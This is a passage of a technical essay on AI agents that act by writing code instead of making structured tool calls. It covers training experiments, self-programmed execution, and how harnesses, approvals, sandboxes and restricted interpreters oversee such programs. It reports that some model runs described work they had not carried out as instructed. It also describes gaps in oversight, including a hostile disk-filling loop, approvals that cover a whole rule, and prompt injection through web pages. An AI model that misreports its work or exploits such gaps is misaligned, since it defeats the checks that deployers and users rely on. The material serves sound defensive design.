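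Overall, the pipeline kept 59.6% of Python runs and 47.6% of JSON runs. It allowed 50 steps per task, and JSON runs could make only one call per step. Leaving out the runs that reached this limit raises the JSON figure to 55.0%, so the limit could explain more than half of the gap. The comparison is also less controlled because the pipeline generated a separate set of tasks for each format.

The Apple team then trained Qwen models on the surviving runs and tested them on two benchmarks of work across several applications:

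| Model | AppWorld, in Python: before | After | OfficeBench, in JSON: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.1% | 36.0% | 4.7% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.2% | 56.6% | 47.4% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 33.2% | 66.5% | 57.9% | 65.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 25.2% | 74.5% | 57.1% | 69.2% |

The gains are larger in Python, but these results aren't a fair comparison of formats because AppWorld and OfficeBench contain different tasks, and the models started much lower on AppWorld, which left them more room to improve. A fair comparison would need the same benchmark in both formats.

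When the project's researchers removed the agent's written reasoning from the training examples, Qwen3.5-9B scored 14 to 21 points lower across the test sets. If two sets of examples differ in both reasoning and format, the difference in reasoning alone could therefore produce a large gap in scores. The researchers also trained models on Simia, a dataset that others had built around OfficeBench's tools. This training cut Qwen3-14B's AppWorld score from 33.2% to 6.5%. They blame Simia's narrow range of applications, though the switch from one benchmark's action format to the other's may have contributed.

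### The same model trained both ways

Li and colleagues came closer to a controlled test with ProgAgent. They trained the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 separately on structured calls, programs, and a hybrid that allowed both. All three formats used the same 215 tasks at four sizes. Each task had a database, a folder of files, about six tools on average, and a Python script that checked the outcome.

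Training had two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate runs by DeepSeek V4 Pro. Li and colleagues collected these runs separately in each format and used the same number from each. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model attempted tasks, and training made the behaviour that earned a reward more likely. This stage had 150 rounds of 32 tasks, with 16 attempts at each task, and an attempt earned a reward only if it passed the check.

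In these results, each trained model uses the format it was trained in:

| Benchmark and model size | Structured: before | Structured: after | Programs: before | Programs: after | Hybrid: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOCA-bench, 8B | 0.3% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 24.3% | 21.7% |
| LOCA-bench, 14B | 0.3% | 9.0% | 0.0% | 38.3% | 31.3% |
| MCP-Atlas, 8B | 7.6% | 19.0% | 3.6% | 38.6% | 30.6% |
| MCP-Atlas, 14B | 12.4% | 29.7% | 3.8% | 45.6% | 38.6% |
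| Toolathlon-Verified, 8B | 2.8% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 9.3% | 7.4% |
| Toolathlon-Verified, 14B | 1.9% | 5.6% | 0.9% | 17.1% | 14.7% |

LOCA-bench tests long tasks with growing amounts of data, and the other two benchmarks use a wide range of MCP tools. On a fourth benchmark, MCPMark, the 14B model averaged 29.7% with programs and 8.0% with structured calls, but all three kinds of training resulted in 4.0% on MCPMark's browser tasks.

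The hybrid models had more freedom but scored lower than those trained only on programs, as the smaller model did in the HyperTool experiment. At 14B, the hybrid ended training with slightly higher reward (0.72 against 0.70), so it learned its training tasks about as well but generalized less well to new ones.

Li and colleagues gave the 14B model trained on structured calls a separate memory tool to manage its context, but this didn't close the gap. The model's score on LOCA-bench rose only from 9.0% to 10.3%.

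#### Whether the gains carry back to structured calls

Li and colleagues also tested each trained model in the other format:

| Benchmark and model size | Trained on structured calls, tested with structured calls | Trained on structured calls, tested with programs | Trained on programs, tested with structured calls | Trained on programs, tested with programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOCA-bench, 8B | 4.0% | 10.7% | 6.0% | 24.3% |
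| LOCA-bench, 14B | 9.0% | 20.7% | 13.9% | 38.3% |
| MCP-Atlas, 8B | 19.0% | 11.8% | 30.6% | 38.6% |
| MCP-Atlas, 14B | 29.7% | 29.0% | 41.6% | 45.6% |

On MCP-Atlas, models trained on programs were better at making structured calls than models trained on structured calls, leading by about 12 points at both model sizes. On LOCA-bench, they led by only two and five points. Nearly all the published LOCA-bench scores are multiples of 1.33 points, which suggests 75 attempts at each of the four data sizes. If so, the interval around the five-point lead just includes zero.

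The transfer on MCP-Atlas is impressive, but it may not come from the program format itself, because the structured-call models had a much poorer second stage of training. Li and colleagues trained them only on the smallest version of each task, since the models earned no reward on the larger ones. Even on the smallest versions, the 14B model's average reward rose only from 0.08 to 0.15 with structured calls, while with programs it rose from about 0.50 to 0.70.

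Low rewards also waste training. The method compares the 16 attempts at a task with one another, so the model learns nothing from a task on which all 16 fail. If every attempt had an 8% chance of success, this would happen on $0.92^{16} \approx 26\%$ of tasks, and it would happen more often if some tasks were harder than others but the average success rate were the same. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) identifies such prompts as a general source of waste in training models to call tools. The model therefore did not have an equal chance to learn each format, even though both were trained for the same number of rounds.

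The intermediate scores on LOCA-bench fit this explanation. After the imitation stage alone, the 14B models trained on programs and on structured calls both scored 6.0% when making structured calls, and at 8B the program-trained model was slightly behind. The program-trained models took the lead only during reinforcement learning. However, Li and colleagues ran a control in which both kinds of training used only the smallest tasks, and there the program-trained models still led with structured calls, by 10.7% to 6.7% at 14B and 7.0% to 3.3% at 8B. They report neither intermediate scores nor this control for MCP-Atlas, where the transfer was largest.

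The poorer second stage can't explain the main result on LOCA-bench, because programs already led by 31.0% to 6.0% after imitation, when each 14B model was tested in the format it was trained on. The choice of tasks is a more serious concern. Li and colleagues kept tasks that DeepSeek could solve with programs, and they designed the tools to return limited amounts of data so that large jobs needed many calls. They also converted the tool calls in the imitation examples from JSON to XML to avoid escaping problems like the newline failure. This probably moved the structured-call models away from the notation that Qwen3 had been trained on most.

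### Whether training widens the gap

Before training, the 14B model scored 8.6 points lower with programs than with structured calls on MCP-Atlas. After training in each format, programs scored 15.9 points higher, but the post-training comparison changes the model as well as the format.

Holding the trained model fixed gives a different picture. Write $s_{SP}$ for the score of a model trained on structured calls and tested with programs, and so on for the other three combinations. A rough estimate of the effect of the format at test time is

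$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(s_{SP} - s_{SS}) + (s_{PP} - s_{PS})\bigr]$$

On MCP-Atlas, switching from structured calls to programs lowered the structured-trained 14B model's score by 0.7 points and raised the program-trained one's by 4.0, an average gain of 1.7. For the 8B models, the changes were −7.2 and +8.0, an average gain of 0.4. Each kind of training shifted the comparison towards its own format, as we would expect from the work of Mu and colleagues, and averaging removes some of that bias. On LOCA-bench, both kinds of model did better with programs, with average gains of 18 points at 14B and 12.5 at 8B.

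When both kinds of training are weighted equally, the format makes almost no difference on MCP-Atlas but a large difference on LOCA-bench, where long results take up much of the context of an agent making structured calls. This fits the structural argument for code much better than the argument from familiarity. The calculation is rough because the two kinds of training were not equally effective.

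In the HyperTool experiment, which trained models on the same tasks in both formats, code also scored 11 to 12 points higher than structured calls. But the evidence that training favours code comes from models with at most 32 billion parameters, mostly on tasks that suit code. Vendors have trained their largest models heavily on structured calls and now also sell programmatic tool calling, so further training could widen or narrow the gap.

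### An experiment that would isolate the format

A cleaner test would start from one base model that had not yet been trained to call tools. The researchers would choose tasks without checking which format solves them, and include some that need judgement as well as loops. They would then write each example solution in both formats with the same reasoning. For the travel task, one version would contain the program and the other would contain the 24 tool calls, followed by the sums.

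Training the two models on equal data means giving them unequal compute. In the earlier invented example with 20 people, a structured run fills about 33,000 tokens of context even with parallel calls, and a program run fills about 5,000. If both models trained on the same number of runs, the structured model would process far more text. Matching the amount of text instead would give the program model six or seven times as many runs. Researchers would have to train both ways and report both results.

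The structured-call model should use a native format with parallel calls. Both models should have the same tools, tool search and descriptions of results, with turn limits high enough that neither runs out. Researchers would test every trained model in both formats and repeat the training with several random seeds. They would also need to hold the system prompt and the template for earlier turns constant, since Liu and colleagues found that such details can change tool-calling scores substantially.

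Training would continue until both models stopped improving in their own formats. If the model that writes programs did better at that point, lack of practice would be a poor explanation for the difference, and most of it would be due to the format.

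## Which decisions move from the harness into the program

Switching from structured calls to code actions changes which part of an agent decides each step of a task, regardless of the effect on the score. With structured calls, the sequence of steps is already flexible. The harness has no plan for the travel task, and the model picks each step after reading the previous results. It could fetch the limits before the expenses, skip Tom Reyes or look him up twice. But every step passes through the harness, which can intervene before the model continues.

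A team that wants a fixed sequence has to write the program itself, perhaps calling a model at one point to read the expense notes. The model wrote the earlier travel program moments before it ran, to answer one manager's question, though it could look like a program the team wrote.

### The travel task, decision by decision

| Decision | With structured calls | With a code action |
|---|---|---|
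| Which tools the agent may use | Harness | Harness for a fixed catalogue; sandbox and account permissions for a shell |
| Which tool to call next | Model, turn by turn | Program, following a plan the model wrote in advance |
| Arguments | Model writes every value | Program computes many of them |
| How often to repeat a step | Model, by requesting more calls | A loop in the program |
| What to do after an error | Harness, or the model once it reads the error | Program if it catches the error, otherwise the model |
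| Which data to discard | Tool's author or harness | Program |
| What the model reads next | Every result, unless the harness shortens it | Whatever the program prints, unless the harness shortens it |
| How much the run may use | Harness | Harness |
| When to stop | Model, or a harness limit | Model or program, or a harness limit |

In both formats, the model chooses which tools to call, with what arguments, in what order and how many times, so these decisions don't really leave the harness. With code actions, the model just makes them earlier, and the harness can no longer return to the model between calls.

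Error handling can leave the harness altogether. Suppose the expense system sometimes times out. The model might put this inside its loop over the employees:

```python
for attempt in range(3):
    try:
        lines = travel_expenses(person["id"], "Q3")
        break
    except TimeoutError:
        lines = []
```

If all three attempts fail for Ines Okoro, `lines` is empty, her total is zero, and the program leaves her off the list. The program then finishes normally, so the manager never learns that her report is missing. A model making structured calls would have the three timeouts in its context and might mention them. Retrying this way is worse with a tool that sends email, because a timeout doesn't prove that the message wasn't sent, and Ines could receive it three times. A team would normally set the retry rule once for each tool, and it can still do so with code actions by putting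 the retry logic in the software behind the stub, where the program can't change it.

Filtering works the same way. The line `if spent > limits[level]` keeps someone who finished five euros under the limit out of the model's context. That suits the manager's question, but if the next question is who came close, the model has to run more code to answer it.

Permission checks can stay in the harness with programmatic tool calling, because the application can still refuse any call. With a shell, it has to rely mostly on the sandbox and the account's permissions. Refusals are harder to handle in a program, though. A model that makes structured calls can read why a person rejected an email and propose another, while a program needs a branch written in advance for that case. This is a good reason to follow OpenAI's advice and keep actions that need approval as direct calls.

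Budgets also stay in the harness, but a cap on turns no longer caps the number of calls, so the harness needs separate limits on calls, running time and money.

### Orchestration as a function

O'Connor (2026), in *Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents*, gives a formal account of the logic that carries an agent from one turn to the next. He defines an *agentic machine* as a triple $(S, p, h)$:

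$$p: S \to P, \qquad h: S \times C \to S \cup \{\mathbf{1}, \uparrow\}$$

$S$ is the set of states the system can be in when it calls the model. The prompt function $p$ turns a state into the text the model reads. The harness function $h$ takes the state and the model's completion (the text it writes) and produces the next state. It can also produce $\mathbf{1}$ if the run has ended, or $\uparrow$ if the computation goes on forever without calling the model again. Because $h$ is deterministic, the state in the travel task has to include the expense database as well as the conversation.

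The *orchestration policy* at a state $x$ is the map $c \mapsto h(x, c)$ from each possible completion to the state that follows it. Roughly, the policy is fixed if some states can't come next, whatever the model writes.

O'Connor illustrates this with a machine that has two states, 0 and 1. The model is given the current state and writes 0 or 1. If the next state is the sum of the current state and the model's digit (counting 1 + 1 as 0), the model can reach either state from either one. If the next state is their product, the model has a choice in state 1 but can never leave state 0. If the next state always equals the current one, what the model writes has no effect.

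An ordinary agent loop restricts the model in this sense. Once Ines's expense lines are in the history, the model can't remove them. They stay there through every later call unless the harness has a rule for trimming the history.

At the other extreme is *self-programmed execution*, or SPE, in which the harness runs the model's completion as a program and that program decides what happens next. O'Connor defines an SPE state as one from which the model can reach every state of the machine, or every state of a copy of the machine that the model couldn't distinguish from the original. He proves that this short program is such a state:

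$$x^* := \text{let } c = \operatorname{lm} q \text{ in } \operatorname{eval} c$$

The machine calls the model with a prompt $q$ and runs whatever the model returns. Each of the machine's states is a program paused at a call to the model. To reach any state, the model only has to write that program, because running it leads directly to the pause.

So the model could install any computable harness, including an ordinary agent loop. But a team could write any program the model could, so O'Connor's distinction is about who writes the policy, not what a policy can do. The model can also limit its own freedom by writing a program that leaves it with fewer choices on the next turn.

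### Four designs on one scale

| Design | What starts the agent's next turn | What the next turn adds to the context | What ends the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct-style calls | Harness | The call and its result | Model answers without a call |
| CodeAct and smolagents | Harness | The program and its output | Model answers, or the program calls `final_answer` |
| Recursive language models | Harness | The program and a short or shortened output | Program marks its answer as final |
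| Self-programmed execution | Program | Whatever the program chooses, with the old context kept or dropped | Program returns without calling the model |

In CodeAct and smolagents, the program handles the work within a turn, but the harness still runs the loop around it. O'Connor therefore groups CodeAct with systems that use code to call tools. In smolagents, the program can also stop the loop by calling `final_answer`.

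*Recursive language models*, mentioned earlier as a way to hand snippets of text to further model calls, go a step further. In the design of *Recursive Language Models* (2025), the user's prompt is a variable in a persistent Python environment, so even a very long document need not enter the model's context. The harness adds only a short description of each program's output to the history, such as its length and opening characters. A more generous version appears in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026), where the model sees up to about 20,000 characters of output and has functions for calling other models. On the travel task, it could use one to judge the excuses:

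```python
verdicts = llm_query_batched(
    ["Is this a good reason to overspend? " + note for note in notes])
```

The main model's program sends the notes to separate model calls, and the main model reads only what the program prints about the verdicts. The program now determines how many calls to make and what each one reads.

This makes budgets and stopping rules more important. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a study that reproduced the design, describes a run in which DeepSeek v3.2, with two levels of nested calls, had to say whether one label was more common than another. It printed derivations for over 12 minutes and never gave the answer in the requested format. In other runs, models kept making new calls to verify answers they had already extracted. A run ends when the program sets a variable called `Final`, but a model that keeps checking never sets it, and the study attributes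 the problem to the lack of any stopping mechanism. The original design therefore usually limits the number of rounds at every level.

After each program, the harness of a recursive language model still starts the main agent's next turn and maintains its history. O'Connor treats this as the difference between recursive language models and SPE, but his own definition may not separate them so clearly. A recursive program could run an agent loop of its own design inside a single turn by repeatedly calling the same model with any prompt and executing the reply, restricted only by the harness's limits on nested calls.

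In SPE, the program makes the call that starts the next turn. Suppose the manager wants to know whether the overspenders had good reasons. In simplified Python, a program that has already found them could end like this:

```python
notes = [claim_notes(person["id"]) for person in over]
self_call("Did these people have a good reason to overspend? "
          + str(over) + str(notes))
```

The model's next context consists of the system's standing instructions and the text in that call. It includes the original program, the employee list or the manager's exact words only if the program puts them in that text.

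Most programs will keep some of the old context, which causes a problem that ordinary harnesses don't have. In SPE, the context is itself a program, and the harness reruns it each time the model adds to it. If an earlier line emailed Ines, rerunning it would email her again. O'Connor wrote SPELL, a dialect of Lisp, to prevent this. Only the last expression in a SPELL program can affect the outside world, so once the model adds a new expression, rerunning the earlier ones has no outside effect. Each turn also starts with fresh variables. This avoids the hidden interpreter state that can confuse a CodeAct agent, but it means the model can't keep a large table in a variable for later turns. It has to copy the table into its context, save it outside the program or fetch it again.

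SPELL's harness keeps more control than the theory suggests. When a program fails, the runtime adds an error message and standard recovery instructions, then calls the model again. This is a fixed policy in the ordinary sense, but not under O'Connor's definition, because the model could still have reached any state by writing a valid program. Nesting limits are harder to reconcile with the definition, because at the limit no completion leads to another turn.

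The deployer still controls permissions. SPELL groups its functions by what they can affect, so the deployer can let an agent read files without letting it write files or run commands. O'Connor therefore argues that SPE is not inherently more dangerous than other ways of using tools. But he acknowledges that it can worsen accidents or misuse if the deployer exposes dangerous functions, because the user has less control over the context from which the model chooses its next action.

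### What models did with the freedom

O'Connor mainly tested GPT-5.4, which had no training in SPELL and learned it from a system prompt of about 3,000 words. He recorded the programs it wrote in 1,125 runs on two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Lite and Terminal-Bench.

The model mostly rebuilt the ordinary agent loop. In 1,079 of the runs, it used a function that calls tools, adds their results to the context and starts another turn. It never directly used the basic self-call, which would have let it compose the next context from scratch. It did combine tools, averaging 2.1 to 3.3 file or shell operations per turn. It rarely used conditions or loops, with `if` appearing in 12 runs and `map`, which applies a function to every item in a list, in 13.

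The model also actively managed its context. In 541 runs, it used a function called `!peek`, which shows it a result for one turn and then removes it. O'Connor had explicitly told it to do this in the system prompt, which describes context as the model's scarcest resource and lists when to use `!peek`. A person had therefore still written much of the policy on context, even though the harness no longer enforced one.

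The savings were large in tokens and smaller in money. These are the results at medium reasoning effort, compared with OpenAI's Codex CLI running the same model:

| Benchmark | SPELL: solved | Codex: solved | SPELL: tokens | Codex: tokens | SPELL: cost | Codex: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 36 of 80 | 39 of 80 | 7.0 million | 51.1 million | $26 | $47 |
| SWE-bench Lite | 171 of 300 | 172 of 300 | 51.4 million | 156.0 million | $102 | $162 |
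| LongBench v2 | 122 of 200 | 135 of 200 | 10.4 million | 35.2 million | $28 | $26 |
| AppWorld | 24 of 57 | 36 of 57 | 10.7 million | 16.4 million | $33 | $11 |

On AppWorld, SPELL solved a third fewer tasks than Codex at three times the cost. The table can't show whether self-programming itself helps or hurts, because Codex is a mature harness that probably resembles the one GPT-5.4 trained in, while SPELL was new to the model. The much simpler mini-swe-agent, which has a fixed loop and one shell tool, solved 44 Terminal-Bench tasks for $31. That is significantly more tasks than the 36 SPELL solved, so the fixed loop didn't hurt performance there.

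GPT-5.4 rarely delegated work to another model call. O'Connor found only two attempts. In one, the agent tried to consult a helper that didn't exist. In the other, while playing the text adventure *Zork*, it asked a plain model for walkthroughs but still failed the task. He also ran 32 SWE-bench tasks with instructions that strongly urged the agent to split up the work, and none of the 29 completed runs created a helper.

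To find out whether the model was unable to write such programs or just didn't choose to, O'Connor set it three games, with eight trials of each:

- In the auction, the program had to collect sealed bids from three separate model calls. All eight trials passed.
- In the telephone game, a loop had to pass a sentence through eight model calls, each of which reworded it. Four trials passed, and only approximately.
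- In twenty questions, the program had to keep a secret animal hidden from the model calls that were guessing it. Seven trials passed.

The model can evidently write more elaborate programs than it chose to write on the coding tasks. But the instructions described each pattern in detail, down to the loop in the telephone game, so passing shows only that the model could implement a policy, not that it could think of a suitable one. With eight trials, the 95% interval for the telephone game runs from about 22% to 78%. Seven of those trials returned a plausible report, so at least three reports described a relay that the program hadn't carried out as instructed.

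In a harder version, the agent had to start helpers that ran at the same time and exchanged messages. GPT-5.4 managed this in 9 of 24 trials and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol in 22 of 24. Sol's figure needs some caution because Sol itself graded the trials and 13 of its 22 successes earned only partial credit. A 15-minute time limit also cut off eight of GPT-5.4's trials but did not work for half of Sol's. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that newer models can take on more of this work without training in SPELL.

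### How much logic shell programs contain

SPELL is an unusual language, so it helps to look at programs in one that models know well. Mak and colleagues analysed the shell commands that agents wrote in their two simulated workplaces, where the shell had outscored the fixed catalogue. These are the figures for agents that had only a shell:

| | TheAgentCompany | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that combine operations | 94.3% | 96.5% |
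| Calls with control-flow markers | 27.5% | 67.8% |
| Typical length | 2 lines | 12 lines |
| Typical number of shell commands | 4 | 1.5 |

Almost every call therefore did more than one simple thing, but the threshold was low. Mak and colleagues counted any call with a pipe, a logical operator, several lines or one of a few other features, so moving to a folder and listing its files in one command would count. The control-flow markers are words such as `for`, `while` and `if`, which show that a program contains a loop or a condition but not that it ran.

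On the APEX-Agents tasks, the models tended to use the shell to launch a longer program, usually in Python, and many of those control-flow markers were in that program rather than in shell code. Removing embedded and quoted code eliminated most of the markers. A harness that inspects only the shell command would detect a call to run Python but miss the code that contains the decisions.

The model often handled retries in a new turn, even though it could have written them into the program. After a failed call, the agent's next call began with the same command 76.3% of the time on TheAgentCompany and 55.8% on APEX-Agents. Repeating a command doesn't prove that the agent was repairing the error, and the count excludes failures that a program handled internally. But the pattern suggests that these agents combined the two approaches, writing short programs and then revising them turn by turn.

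### Programs that outlast their task

An agent can keep a program it wrote for one run and use it in later ones. In their survey *Code as Agent Harness*, Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026) distinguish the infrastructure that a deployer provides from the code that agents create while working. That code includes temporary tools and tests, as well as reusable skills that agents keep and share. When an agent saves programs, the decision about what belongs in its toolkit also moves to the agent.

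Mak and colleagues tested this by giving shell agents a folder that persisted from task to task and encouraging them to save useful scripts there:

| Benchmark and model | Scripts created | Used at least once | Reused in a later task |
|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 | 21 | 19 | 12 |
| TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | 12 | 10 | 6 |
| APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | 32 | 29 | 14 |
| APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

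Agents reused 42 of the 75 scripts in later tasks. Some were used often. On APEX-Agents, a script for extracting text from documents appeared in 254 of the 960 runs. Many of the other scripts the agents wrote duplicated tools in the fixed catalogue, such as those for reading RocketChat messages or searching spreadsheets.

The saved scripts made no detectable difference to the scores. Compared with agents that had only a shell, agents that also had the folder scored 1.6 points lower on TheAgentCompany (95% interval −3.6 to +0.3) and 0.2 points lower on APEX-Agents (−2.4 to +2.0). The folder also didn't save tokens on the tasks where agents used their scripts. On APEX-Agents, those tasks took an average of 63,000 more tokens than the same tasks with the shell alone, though agents may have used their scripts more often when a task was already going badly.

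Reused scripts weren't more reliable than new code. With Opus 4.8, both worked about equally often. With GPT-5.5 on APEX-Agents, calls to reused scripts succeeded 80.1% of the time, compared with 86.2% for fresh commands, mostly because the agent more often passed an old script arguments that the script rejected. A model that returns to its own script in a later task has to learn the script's interface again, as it would for a tool someone else had written.

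## Checking a program that exists for one run

Software teams mostly check code before they rely on it. In *code review*, a second programmer reads a change. *Unit tests* run small parts of the software on inputs with known answers, and *static analysis* looks for errors without running the code. *Version control* records every change, so the team can see which version was running when something broke and restore an earlier one. These practices depend on the program existing before its first use and staying the same between runs, so that a test passed on Monday is evidence of how the same code will behave on Tuesday.

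The travel program breaks both assumptions, since the model wrote it for one question and may write a different program if the manager asks again next quarter. The team can store each program after it runs, which helps an investigation, but the team has no earlier version to restore.

The team can still measure how often the model writes a bad program, by running the same request many times on prepared data and counting the correct answers. If all $n$ runs succeed, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is

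$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Even after 300 correct programs in a row, 1% of requests could still produce a wrong report. The estimate also applies only to the model, prompt, tools and kind of request the team tested.

An agent that makes structured calls has a similar problem, since nobody reviews its sequence of calls in advance. But the team can at least test the harness's rules for handling retries and long results. A model that acts in code may write those rules again for each task.

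### What the usual methods still cover

Much of an agent that acts in code is ordinary software. The runtime, tools, permission checks and logging exist before the manager's question, so the team can review and test them as usual. In Microsoft's *CodeAct in Agent Framework* (2026), the tools are code that developers have reviewed and shipped, while the program that connects them runs in a small virtual machine that the framework creates for that one execution. When the program calls a tool, the developer's application runs that tool outside the virtual machine, with the application's own access to files, networks and passwords.

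The sandbox therefore restricts the program but not the tools. If an agent needs a file outside the sandbox, Microsoft recommends writing a narrow tool for that one operation instead of giving the program wider access. The team can then review the tool once, no matter which programs call it later.

A program can be wrong even if its tools are correct. All three travel tools could pass every test while the program adds yen to euros, or leaves out Ines Okoro because the request for her expense report timed out. The call log would contain valid requests and genuine responses, because the mistake is in how the program handled the responses.

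Fixed code can be hard to check too. *Harness Handbook* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes large harnesses that spread a single behaviour over several files and stages of execution, so a developer can easily miss one of the places that implement it. A ten-line program may be much easier to read than the retry logic in such a harness. But someone would have to read each new program, whereas one careful reading of the harness covers every run until its code changes.

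### Approving a call or approving a plan

A harness can check a structured call by itself. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes a mode that restricts the model's output so that the arguments always match the tool's declared format. This ensures that `employee_id` contains text, but not that E07 is the right employee. A person can check that if the harness pauses for approval before running the call.

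Suppose the agent has found the people who overspent and now wants to suspend their company cards. With structured calls, the approval request names one employee and one action. The approver knows exactly what will happen, but can't tell from the request how many more suspensions will follow or how the agent chose these people. With a code action, the approver might see this:

```python
for person in over:
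    suspend_card(person["id"])
```

An approver who reads the full program can see how it fills the list `over` and what it does to everyone on it, but not who will be on it, because the program hasn't fetched the expenses yet. The approver is agreeing to a rule for choosing whom to suspend. If the program adds yen to euros without converting them, the list might contain most of the department, and that single approval would cover every suspension.

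In Microsoft's framework, approval currently applies to the whole program. If any tool available to programs needs approval, every program needs it, including one that never calls that tool. A developer can also offer the same tool as a direct call, and the approval rule then depends on whether the model calls it from a program or directly. Microsoft's *CodeAct* recommends direct calls when each side effect should stay visible to the user, or when each call needs its own approval.

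Other runtimes can pause a program at a tool call. In OpenAI's version, an MCP tool's approval policy can pause the program until someone approves the call. *Monty* describes the software company Pydantic's interpreter for model-written Python, which can save a program's entire state at a tool call and continue after a person has answered. An early version gave the application the function's name and arguments at each pause. An approver could then see both the rule in the program and the employee it was about to apply to.

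Twenty suspensions still require 20 approval requests. If the approver refuses the twelfth, eleven cards are already suspended, so the program needs a sensible way to stop partway through.

### When a loop fails halfway

Suppose the finance team has approved 20 expense claims, and the agent writes this program to pay them:

```python
for claim in approved_claims("engineering", "Q3"):
    pay_claim(claim["id"], claim["amount"])
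print("All claims paid")
```

The first eleven payments succeed. The twelfth call times out, the program stops with an error, and the last eight payments never start. The twelfth may have gone through despite the timeout. The model receives an error message with the failing line but no record of the eleven completed payments, because the program would have printed only at the end. If the model treats this as an ordinary crash and runs the program again, it will pay at least eleven people twice.

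An agent that makes structured calls can hit the same timeout, but its context then contains eleven receipts and one error, so it can see where to resume. An agent with a persistent interpreter can also recover, because the variable `claim` still holds the twelfth claim. OpenAI's runtime discards its variables between programs, so the model would have to check the payment system to find out where to resume.

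A more careful program keeps its own account:

```python
paid, uncertain = [], []
for claim in approved_claims("engineering", "Q3"):
    try:
        pay_claim(claim["id"], claim["amount"])
        paid.append(claim["id"])
    except TimeoutError:
        uncertain.append(claim["id"])
        break
print({"paid": paid, "uncertain": uncertain})
```

The team can ask for this in the prompt, but the model may not always write it. Changing the tool is more dependable. OpenAI advises developers to make calls *idempotent* where possible, so that repeating a call has no further effect. For example, `pay_claim` could record the ID of each claim it pays and return the original receipt if the same ID arrives again. The team can review and test that behaviour once, and it prevents double payment even if a later program handles errors badly.

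OpenAI attaches the program's ID to each tool call the program makes, so the application can list the completed payments from its own records even if the program printed nothing. OpenAI also suggests prompting the model to stay within a maximum number of retries and not to repeat completed calls. The model may not follow these instructions, so the tool still needs its own protection.

### Checks before and during the run

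A harness can also examine or restrict the program itself. For the travel and payment programs, the main checks would work like this:

| Check | A fault it can catch | A fault it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | Invalid Python, as in the newline failure | Any mistake in a valid program |
| Type check against stubs | Looking up `level` in a piece of text | Adding yen to euros |
| Import allowlist | Importing a package that can run system commands | Misuse of a permitted package |
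| Restricted interpreter | A loop that never ends | A short loop that pays the wrong people |
| Sandbox | Opening a file that the deployer hasn't shared | Harm done through a permitted tool |
| Check at each tool call | One payment above the limit | Many small payments, unless the check keeps a running total |

A type checker compares how a program uses its data with the kinds of data its functions declare. In Pydantic's *Type Checking*, the developer declares each tool as a stub, and the checker can report a mismatch before the program runs. The harness can then send the report to the model and ask it to try again. This could catch some of the wrong guesses about results that hurt the code agents in Rai's simulated office. However, Rai's early stubs barely described the results, so a checker would have had little to compare the code against.

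#### Hugging Face's restricted interpreter

By default, smolagents runs programs in an interpreter that Hugging Face wrote for this purpose. According to Hugging Face's *Secure code execution*, the interpreter turns the program into a syntax tree (a structured representation of the code) and executes it one operation at a time. It raises an error at any operation that Hugging Face hasn't defined. Programs can import only a short list of packages, such as `math` and `datetime`, unless the developer adds others.

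A list of allowed packages needs care, because one package can give access to another. Even a harmless-looking package such as Python's `random` gives access to `os`, which can run system commands. The interpreter blocks that access separately. It also stops a `while` loop after a million iterations, and Hugging Face's *Python code executors* gives a default time limit of 30 seconds for each execution.

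Hugging Face says that no local Python sandbox can be completely secure, and its newer documentation warns that its local Python executor "is not a security sandbox". In one example, a developer allows the image package Pillow, and a hostile model writes a loop that fills the disk with 10,000 images. The program breaks none of the executor's rules, because it uses a permitted package and stays far below the limit of a million iterations.

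For untrusted code, Hugging Face recommends a remote executor or a container. Its sample container has 512 megabytes of memory, allows at most 100 processes and runs under an account with few privileges. A developer would also have to limit disk space to stop the image program. Data returned from the sandbox can also be a risk, because loading Python's `pickle` format can run code. Hugging Face's remote executors therefore exchange only JSON by default.

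#### OpenAI's JavaScript runtime

OpenAI leaves most capabilities out of its runtime instead of blocking them one by one. Besides lacking the network and filesystem access described earlier, the runtime can't start other processes and doesn't include Node.js, the usual environment for running JavaScript outside a browser. A program can return results only through two functions, one for text and one for images. Pydantic takes a similar approach with Monty, which gains capabilities only when its developers explicitly add them.

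Because the runtime contains so little, the most important check comes when a program calls a tool. OpenAI tells developers to check every call's arguments and permissions, even when the call comes from a program OpenAI hosts, and to require approval for high-impact actions however the model takes them. OpenAI's example response includes the program's source code alongside its first pending calls, so an application can scan the whole program before running any of its own tools, although a tool OpenAI hosts may already have run by then.

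### Fixing the program before it sees the data

In *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) have the model finish its program before it sees any content from the live website. Their main concern is *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in a web page. An agent that reads pages between actions might follow those instructions. In their system, Baya, the model that writes the program never reads the pages, so nothing on them can make it add a step.

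The researchers first build a list of trusted operations for each website. Each entry gives the operation's arguments and results, what must be true before the call, what the call changes, and which errors it can raise. The model searches this list, writes a Python program and tests it against invented responses. A separate process then runs the program on the live site.

If the program fails, the model can revise it up to three times. It receives only its old program and a restricted error message, so a hostile product review can't reach the model that way. But the model also can't look at the site to see which changes the failed program made, so in a task like paying the 20 claims, the new program would have to check for them.

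Baya shows that a program for one run can have unit tests, but tests based on documentation can't reveal where the documentation is wrong. Chow and colleagues describe a program that adds clothing to a wishlist. The website's documentation calls the quantity optional, but the live site returns an error without it. A test can still check that the program reports the error instead of claiming success. Since the same model writes the program and its tests, a wrong belief about the data may appear in both.

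#### Programs against JSON plans

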